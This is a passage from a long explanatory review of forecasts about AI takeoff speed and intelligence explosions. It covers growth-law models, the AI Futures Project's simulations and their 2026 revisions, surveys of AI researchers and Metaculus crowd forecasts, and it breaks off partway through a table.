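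The time each loop of improvement takes makes a takeoff lasting days much harder to explain. Some loops are very short, such as an AI redesigning the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades.

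Ord finds one sequence particularly plausible. Progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as automation shortens each round, settles into a faster exponential pace once the rounds can't get much shorter, and finally levels off. An observer in the accelerating phase could not tell from recent growth alone how long the acceleration would last. A curve whose monthly growth rate kept rising from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and so on would have no vertical asymptote, even though it looks explosive. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

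Even perfect measurement might not give a precise date. In a version of the model by Li and colleagues where discoveries arrive at random, the margin of error stays proportional to the expected wait, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter. If the expected wait falls from ten months to one, the margin of error also shrinks by a factor of ten, so the forecast is no more precise relative to the time remaining.

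### More researchers or better ones

In all these equations, A measures efficiency, so when A doubles, the company can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and says that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. It isn't obvious that any number of copies of a mediocre researcher would amount to a superintelligence. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

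Chan and colleagues assume that when more efficient training produces smarter systems instead of more copies, the gain in intelligence is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable". An explosion could be more likely than it implies, since one brilliant researcher may achieve what thousands of ordinary ones can't. It could also be less likely, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

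Tadepalli's October 2026 paper replaces part of this assumption. He notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks within that share.

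An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two determines the long-run outcome. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for its own tasks, but the project is limited by how fast people finish the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the workforce never grows.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, each of which has to exceed 1. He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives a return of 1.07. He estimates capability by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that AI completes in half of its attempts. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He estimates that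 each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. The resulting return for capability is 3.45.

These central estimates suggest that capability is improving more than fast enough, while efficiency is improving only just fast enough. But the 95 percent intervals are wide (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability). When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

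The estimate for capability depends on strong assumptions. It uses 96 tasks with known human completion times, treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard, and assumes the same pattern holds for much longer projects. An AI could complete week-long programming tasks and still be poor at choosing a research direction, which may take an expert only an afternoon. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of compute for either could stop an explosion that is possible in the model.

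An explosion doesn't require full automation in this model, either. People always keep some share of the tasks, but an explosion can happen if that share shrinks quickly enough, so it could begin before AGI. Cunningham and colleagues, who also allow for partial automation, make a rough estimate of how near the threshold is. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, and they put the recent figure at about 9 percent and rising. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of them call this calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how much improvements in models speed up the search for better algorithms, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

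Capability as Tadepalli models it still doesn't fully capture intelligence. Once AI can do a task, his model treats any further improvement in quality as a gain in efficiency, so doing the task brilliantly is equivalent to doing it adequately with fewer resources. The model can represent AI taking over research from people, but it has no point at which AI greatly surpasses them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an explosion could stop short of superintelligence. The loop requires only the skills that improve AI algorithms, many of which are easy to practise because a computer can check the results. Skills such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. AI research could then accelerate enormously while these skills improved at an ordinary pace. The resulting AI would be far better than any person at designing AI, but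 it would not be a superintelligence and might not even qualify as AGI.

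## Forecasting models that estimate both thresholds

The growth law shows whether automated research would speed itself up, but not when research would be automated. Forecasting models estimate that date. They start with today's AI systems, chips and research staff, simulate how these change in small time steps, and record when the simulated AI passes each milestone, including AGI (or something close to it) and superintelligence. Modellers repeat the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Every run produces an AGI date and a takeoff length, so they can report the median of both.

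### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model has one main input for the date of AGI and another for the length of the run-up to it. The first is the effective compute needed to train AGI. Davidson borrowed this approach from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain. In the model, AGI arrives when bigger budgets, better chips and better software together raise effective compute to that level.

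The second input is how much less effective compute AI would need to readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks than to reach AGI. Davidson's central guess was 10,000 times less, or 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. AI would cross that gap in four years if effective compute grew tenfold every year, or in two years if it grew a hundredfold every year. At tenfold growth, making both requirements ten times larger would delay each threshold by a year, so the time between them would still be four years.

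In the full model, growth accelerates because AI helps with research. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of these tasks, which improves software and chips and makes effective compute rise faster. By the time AGI arrives, which in this model means AI that can do all of the tasks, AI has already been speeding up research for years.

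With Davidson's own settings, the model gives a date of 2040 for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the model as Cotra's calculation with an added term for recursive self-improvement, and reports that the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043. If that term accounts for the whole shift, research by pre-AGI systems makes the median ten years earlier.

Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with newer data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new data change the model's estimate of how quickly AI will reach AGI, but they don't show whether 10,000 is the right size for the gap.

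Epoch AI's GATE model kept the brain-based estimate of the training requirement, the division of research into tasks, and the feedback from automating them. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. Both models continue past full automation, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither team claims its model handles that period well. The models are more useful for forecasting the date of AGI and the years just before it than for forecasting foom.

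### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with separate forecasts for the date and the takeoff. The first was for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company would be if its programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies each. The second covered the milestones from there to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work during that step. For example, a step that would take people two years takes three months if AI makes the work eight times as fast.

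In the model, the speed-up kept growing, and each doubling of it took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. That ratio came from r, which did more than any other number to make the takeoff fast. The forecasters had worked out r crudely, from their own estimate of how long people would need to do the research for the first step, which nobody had yet done.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI gets from full coding automation to superintelligence in about a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that coding agents start to boost AI research substantially in 2027, the resulting intelligence explosion passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped create the scenario, gave later medians for the superhuman coder, 2028 and 2030 respectively.

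FutureSearch, which contributed to the core forecasts, expected the events to come much later, even if they unfolded as described. Real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and programmers need to know a lot about their organisation and its surroundings. The AI Futures Project later accepted part of this. In its next model, experiments shared a limited supply of chips, which alone delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year. But chips were still the bottleneck in the model, and Kokotajlo wanted to think more about steps that must happen in sequence.

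### From coder to superintelligence

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two forecasts with one simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. These are its main milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Working alone on 5 percent of the company's computing power, it gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
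| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all of the company's AI research, so that human researchers add nothing | It passes the coding test and judges research as well as a staff whose members all match the company's best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States |
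| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional |

TED-AI is the milestone closest to AGI, though it is slightly harder to reach. The test for superintelligence is based on the spread of human ability. For example, if the best people at a task are four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence has to be twelve above that median.

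The first stage of the simulation ends with the Automated Coder. The modellers originally estimated its date by extending the trend in METR's measurements of AI's time horizons on coding tasks and guessing what horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff. They lowered the trend for an expected slowdown in chips, investment and hiring, and raised it for AI's help with its own development. They also made each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doubling in his version, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With a faster doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030.

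The length of takeoff depends on a different skill, which the modellers call research taste. This is the ability to choose a direction, pick experiments and learn from the results. Suppose two laboratories each have enough chips for a hundred experiments a month. If five of the first laboratory's experiments lead to improvements and twenty of the second's do, the second makes progress four times as fast on the same hardware. The second stage, from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, is fast if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly. It is also faster if faster coding speeds up research a lot before the company runs short of chips for experiments.

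In the third stage AI does all the research. Better coding matters less and less, because writing programs is no longer the bottleneck for experiments. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve what the modellers call a taste-only singularity. AI with better taste finds improvements that give the next AI still better taste, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before, without any new chips or better coding. This happens only if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth law has a similar condition, but there the number of researchers grows instead of their skill.

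With the median settings, if only taste improves, each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years at that rate. They take five years if all are equal, and 1.6 years if each lasts 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the *AI 2027* model.

Taste alone is enough for faster and faster doublings in 38 percent of the simulations. Some of the others avoid stalling because the simulated company keeps buying chips. In some runs, the explosion fizzles out, and AI can't become superintelligent until more computing power is available. In the fastest runs, AI goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. The older model did not include growth in computing power, which made very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely and those in between less likely.

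The new model gives a lower chance of a fast takeoff mostly because of its estimate of how quickly AI research taste improves. The modellers had no long record of research taste to extrapolate, so they used how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how comparable those measures are to research taste.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43 percent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent for his own forecast because the model leaves out automated chip design, automated factories and wider economic growth, which could keep a takeoff going if software alone could not. A company with a vast supply of AI labour could also turn to research that needs fewer chips. He also moved the model's dates about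 a year and a half later, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages.

Lifland's interval runs from the coder to superintelligence, with AGI arriving in between. If AI covers the whole interval within a year, it must get from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year. His figures therefore imply at least a 30 percent chance that takeoff, as usually measured from AGI, lasts less than a year. The chance could be much higher, because it also includes runs that take two years to get from coder to AGI and then six months to reach superintelligence.

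### An explosion that begins before AGI

A Superhuman AI Researcher has to write code and judge experiments, but it doesn't have to draft contracts or teach children, so it can exist before AGI does. In these models, it is enough to start an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Model, as in *AI 2027*, AI typically masters AI research first, and AGI arrives during the explosion. In the traditional argument for foom, AGI arrives first and then takes up AI research.

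Suppose a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2030, TED-AI in September and superintelligence the following March. The takeoff lasts six months if measured from TED-AI, the nearest equivalent to AGI, but the intelligence explosion lasts fourteen months because it starts with the Superhuman AI Researcher. For most of the eight months before TED-AI, the company's AI might still give customers faulty legal advice.

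In such a history, the explosion partly determines when AGI arrives. Without the speed-up from automated research, the same company might have needed until 2036 to reach TED-AI. One piece of evidence can therefore change a forecaster's estimates of both the date of AGI and the length of takeoff. A forecaster who learns that AI research taste is improving slowly should expect a longer takeoff and, in many cases, a later AGI. Learning that AI has become better at accountancy may lead the forecaster to expect AGI sooner without changing when they expect the explosion to start.

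The order is uncertain. Deciding which experiment to run next may be among the last things people do better than AI, in which case the Superhuman AI Researcher and AGI would arrive together, much as Yudkowsky guessed in 2008. By its makers' own account, the model converts skill at AI research into general skill only very roughly, which makes its date for TED-AI less certain than its dates for earlier milestones. Even so, a government that waits for a system to qualify as AGI before it prepares for an explosion is relying on the traditional order, in which AGI comes first.

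### How the dates moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly. The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead gave for the Automated Coder. Halstead published his first forecast in August.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
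| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Medians show little of the forecasters' uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile range was June 2027 to October 2070.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in coding. The new estimates had time horizons doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5 months in the old estimate. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The median dates for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, a shift similar to that for the Automated Coder. The gap between the two hardly changed, although small adjustments made Kokotajlo's forecast takeoff slightly faster.

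By August the group had found the time horizon too ambiguous to rely on alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of their forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

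The starting value is hard to measure. If uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If it was 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the result is autumn 2027. A third method extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the coder. The forecasters found this mildly encouraging, but they had guessed key inputs to each method and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their views.

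These methods do not estimate what happens after the coder arrives. In August, the model also began to simulate the leading company's training runs, because better software does little for an AI's abilities until a company trains a model with it. This made the model's takeoffs somewhat slower, as Ord's work on generation times would suggest, although the coder's forecast date moved closer.

The forecasters then adjusted the model's takeoffs by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland made theirs faster. Halstead capped the time from coder to TED-AI at ten, five or two years in three quarters of his runs, to allow for automated chip research and production. In a quarter of the runs he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that a simple model might miss. The AI Futures Project said that all its forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a law slowed development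 and the dates proved wrong, that would not show that the model was wrong.

The group also checks its forecasts more crudely, by comparing events with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff would start later and last about a year and a half instead of a year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

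A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, uplift was at only 17 percent of the predicted level. A reply from the *AI 2027* side noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, but only indirect evidence about takeoff, which depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The objection was strong on that point until November.

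### The November forecast

On 10 November 2026 the group brought its dates forward again. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself might account for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

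That is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on more than labour. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, explains how the group compared the figure with *AI 2027*. Early in that scenario, AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by 50%, but better algorithms are only part of what improves an AI model. When the group reproduced the scenario's path in its newer forecasting model, overall progress reached 1.7 times the historical pace around April 2027. On this measure, actual progress was about five months ahead of the scenario, although it had seemed to be behind.

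All the forecasters now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

These forecasts give dates, but they also limit one interval, since both milestones can fall within 2027 only if AI gets from automated research to general expertise in under a year. They don't include a new estimate of the time from TED-AI to superintelligence, which is the takeoff that "foom" usually refers to.

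The group reached its date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. A linear extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste gives July 2027, or September after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating the uplift its staff report gives mid-2028. None of these calculations includes further acceleration from AI.

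The earliest date, a median of February 2027, came from the AI Futures Model when the forecasters kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR's figures implied. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because acceleration built up less steeply in the histories that met both conditions than in most of those that met only the first.

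February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Filtering keeps the few runs that happened to match, whatever combination of inputs made them match. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at the company by September 2026. That may be true. Halstead had mentioned preliminary results in August from P-Zero Research, which showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 performing as well as human experts on research problems that have checkable answers. But many problems in real research don't have checkable answers, and a run can match the speed-up while being wrong about its cause.

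### What the modellers think they got wrong

The model has now missed in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared it with the version behind *AI 2027*. With median inputs, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. The group broke the difference of nearly five years down roughly as follows:

- about two years from a smaller speed-up by AI before the coder arrives;
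- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments use;
- about one year from slower expected growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year from revised inputs, mostly concerning time horizons.

The two-year difference between the models had several causes. The old model in effect assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, so doubling research effort would permanently double the pace of improvement. It also contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI helps progress toward the coder. In the new model, the group also chose a more pessimistic path for that help.

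The first two changes corrected mistakes and were right regardless of what happened later. The third was a judgement about something that METR's report called into question eleven months later. Lifland and colleagues now infer that AI's benefit to software research has recently been growing by a larger factor with each point of capability. They considered both different inputs and changes to the model's structure as explanations for the forecasting miss, but described the analysis as highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions.

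Better data would help with only some of this. The group has evidence for some of the model's inputs and guesses the rest by intuition. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether an AI could replace a coding staff once it could finish month-long tasks 80 percent of the time, or whether it would need a time horizon of a hundred years. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thought that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular inputs. He also expected little new evidence on takeoff during 2026. He was partly right, since the METR report is evidence about acceleration before full automation, but nobody has yet observed a Superhuman AI Researcher improving itself.

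### Whether automated research leads to AGI

The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose own model separates efficiency from capability, disputes the inference from the METR report to AGI. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that the report is evidence only about how far AI has automated AI research. People who expect AGI to take a long time often accept that AI research will be automated. But they doubt that an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because other fields need data that it can't generate on its own chips. The AI Futures Model treats that broader ability as one more milestone along the same path. The report gave people who rejected this assumption in October no reason to accept it in November.

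Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR found that growth in training compute could not explain it, but did not rule out growth in experiment compute as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, twice the usual amount of experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's contribution did not change.

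If Tadepalli is right, the forecasters selected the wrong simulated histories, and February 2027 is too early. The objection weakens the straight-line extrapolation of research taste less, because that method extends the recent pace regardless of its cause. It also gives 2027, but it would fail if the company could not keep adding chips at the same rate.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have absorbed months earlier. Unlike Tadepalli's sceptics, he expects the remaining step to be short, since a company with such a researcher can use it to build better AI.

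Tadepalli and Mowshowitz do not clearly separate the two thresholds. Tadepalli describes the forecast for TED-AI as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, and Mowshowitz counts both the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI as forms of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project uses "superintelligence" for a later stage than either, so "superintelligence in 2027" in this debate may refer to a forecast of AGI.

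Watching what automated researchers can teach their successors could settle the disagreement about data. If they find ways to learn a new field from very few examples, AGI could follow within months. Otherwise, the lopsided progress that Cunningham and colleagues describe becomes more likely, and an explosion that began before AGI might also end before reaching it.

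## Surveys and crowd forecasts that ask the two questions separately

Researchers who survey experts about advanced AI usually ask only when it will arrive. A few also ask how soon far more capable AI would follow if human-level AI already existed. This separates respondents' estimates of takeoff speed from their uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, a question that combines the timing of AGI with the speed of the takeoff after it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 67.5 percent of those who replied chose "more than 25 years" and 25 percent chose "never". The answer "more than 25 years" is consistent with both a late AGI followed by foom and an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff.

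### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked separately when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and how soon AI would then greatly surpass humans. They ran the survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they approached replied. They defined HLMI as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is mostly an easier standard than AGI, which has to match professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2040. If HLMI did exist, the median estimate was a 10 percent chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years.

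The answers varied considerably between groups of respondents. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave medians of 5 and 50 percent, while the 72 who had attended conferences on AGI gave 15 and 90. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* objects that researchers who specialise in AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. The conference attendees did expect AGI ten years earlier than the most-cited authors, as well as a faster takeoff. They were also the largest of the four groups, so their answers strongly influenced the pooled figure of 75 percent.

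AI Impacts has since run three larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports those of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts listed no newer survey in January 2026, so the 2023 answers are the latest. These surveys use a much stricter definition of HLMI, which has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

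| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Far better than people within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 10% | 60% |

Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the takeoff answers did not change. Researchers apparently saw recent progress as a reason to expect HLMI sooner, but not a faster takeoff. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the survey suggests, because only about 280 of the 2,778 respondents answered the takeoff question (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, a preprint of the same work). People also tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 10 percent while many individual views change.

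The constant 10 percent is also odd because the starting point changed. In the 2012–13 survey, takeoff started from AI as good as a typical worker in most professions. In the later surveys, it started from AI that already beat human workers at everything, so less further progress was needed and a careful respondent should have given a higher probability. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys had different respondents, but it suggests that people answer from a general feeling about whether takeoff will be fast and pay little attention to where it begins.

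Taken at face value, the 2023 answers imply that foom is possible but unlikely. The probability at 2 years is 10 percent, and a takeoff of days or months can be no more likely than that. If the probability rose in a straight line from there to 60 percent at 30 years, it would reach 50 percent after about 24 years.

Researchers gave a median 20 percent chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and 80 percent within thirty. Both figures are higher than those for vastly better AI. The two sets of answers can be consistent, since an enormous number of AI workers could speed up invention even if none of them was much cleverer than a person.

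Other respondents judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, which held that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Because the argument concerns what "could" happen to technology over five years, someone could accept it and still expect superintelligence to take a decade, so this result does not mean a 50 percent chance of foom.

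### How wording and samples affect the answers

AI Impacts asked some respondents when all occupations would be automated, instead of all tasks (HLMI). In the 2023 survey, they gave full automation of labour an even chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job as well. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Those asked about occupations had first considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

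The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 or 50 years. The first form produced a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 17 years, and the second produced the same chance in 34 years.

The question format may have affected the takeoff answers too. AI Impacts asked for the chance of vastly better AI 2 and 30 years after HLMI, and asking for the chance at fixed times produces later forecasts for HLMI. If the format has the same effect on takeoff, the surveys make researchers look more sceptical of foom than they are. One way to check would be to ask some of them how many years after HLMI superintelligence would have an even chance of existing.

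A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and a follow-up survey show how much a forecast can depend on the definition of AGI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's results on AI timelines, reports that superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave a 21 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and superforecasters from the same tournament gave it only a 13 percent chance even by 2070. They seem to have expected Bostrom to apply a much lower standard.

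Samples can also mislead. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, but Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject beforehand and found no sign of a large bias. Just 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This eases the concern that enthusiasts filled in the survey, but it also means that most of the answers were quick guesses.

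Expertise in AI does not guarantee good long-range forecasts. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents gave very different answers to many questions, so only some of them can be close to the truth. Forecasters can do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one survey's median forecasts of scores on AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. That survey's respondents were largely junior AI professionals who expected HLMI by 2040. These results don't test anyone's judgement about takeoff, which has not happened yet.

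### Metaculus on the interval

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and update them as news arrives. Two of its questions are about the time between "weak AGI" and superintelligence. In May 2020, Matthew Barnett asked how many months after weak AGI the first superintelligent oracle would arrive. An oracle is an AI that answers questions but does not act in the world. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, which another user, casens, posted in December 2021, is the same question about the first superintelligent AI of any kind.

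The table gives the community's median answers and its median date for weak AGI. The middle half is the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Forecast made | Weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Middle half | Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle | Date of weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12 to 142 months | 19.7 months | 2 October 2027 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8 to 120 months | – | – |
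| October 2025 | 32.6 months | – | 22.4 months | 27 September 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | 28.1 months | 8 to 117 months | – | 3 September 2027 |

On casens's question, the median interval fell by a third between late 2024 and mid-2026, while the forecast date of weak AGI moved by only a month. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date moved while the takeoff estimates held steady. So forecasters can revise either estimate without revising the other. But the crowd forecasting the interval is fairly small, and it grew from 283 people to 357 over this period, so some of the fall may reflect who joined.

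The oracle forecasts are shorter, presumably because answering questions is only part of what a superintelligence would have to do, but they are no more certain. In October 2025 their middle half ranged from 5 to 159 months, and in early 2025 Metaculus forecasters put almost 15 percent probability on more than thirty years.

The range is similarly wide for superintelligent AI, so the median is a poor summary of the forecast. In July 2025 the crowd on Metaculus gave a median of 30 months between weak AGI and superintelligent AI, with a 1 percent chance that the gap would be within about a day and a 12 percent chance that it would be more than fifty years.

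By mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of superintelligence within about eight months of weak AGI, and nearly 50 percent within two years. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 10 percent for two years. Part of the difference may come from timing, since AI improved greatly between the two forecasts. People who choose to forecast this question are probably also more interested in fast takeoffs than the average AI researcher. The different starting points can't explain why the Metaculus forecasts are shorter, because the Metaculus interval starts from a lower level of ability, which should make it longer.

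### What "weak AGI" does to the answer

Metaculus defines a weakly general AI as a system that passes a fixed set of tests. The 2022 tournament defined "advanced AI" similarly, with four requirements that Hadshar lists. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions across many expert fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn an old Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. A system could do all of this and still be unable to manage a building project or handle a lawsuit from beginning to end.

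Measuring from weak AGI therefore makes takeoff look longer than measuring from AGI. Suppose weak AGI arrives in September 2027, AGI in March 2029 and superintelligence in January 2030. The Metaculus interval is then 28 months, almost exactly the crowd's median, but takeoff from AGI lasts only 10 months. The crowd gives a 25 percent chance of superintelligence within about eight months of weak AGI. If AGI arrives between the two, the crowd's implied chance of a takeoff from AGI that short is at least 25 percent.

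Easier tests make this effect larger. If someone established that an existing system had already met the criteria, the interval would lengthen immediately, even though nobody had changed their mind about AGI or superintelligence.

### Why the medians look inconsistent

Metaculus also has a question about the first "general AI", which has to meet a higher standard than weak AGI. In mid-2026 the median date for it was 8 November 2030, 38 months after the median for weak AGI. Forecasters expected superintelligent AI only 28 months after weak AGI. Combining these figures puts superintelligence ten months before general AI, which makes little sense if superintelligence has to be general.

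The forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. Medians can't generally be subtracted, just as they can't be added. Imagine a forecaster who thinks these three cases are equally likely:

| | AGI arrives | Takeoff lasts | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, long takeoff | 2027 | 10 years | 2037 |
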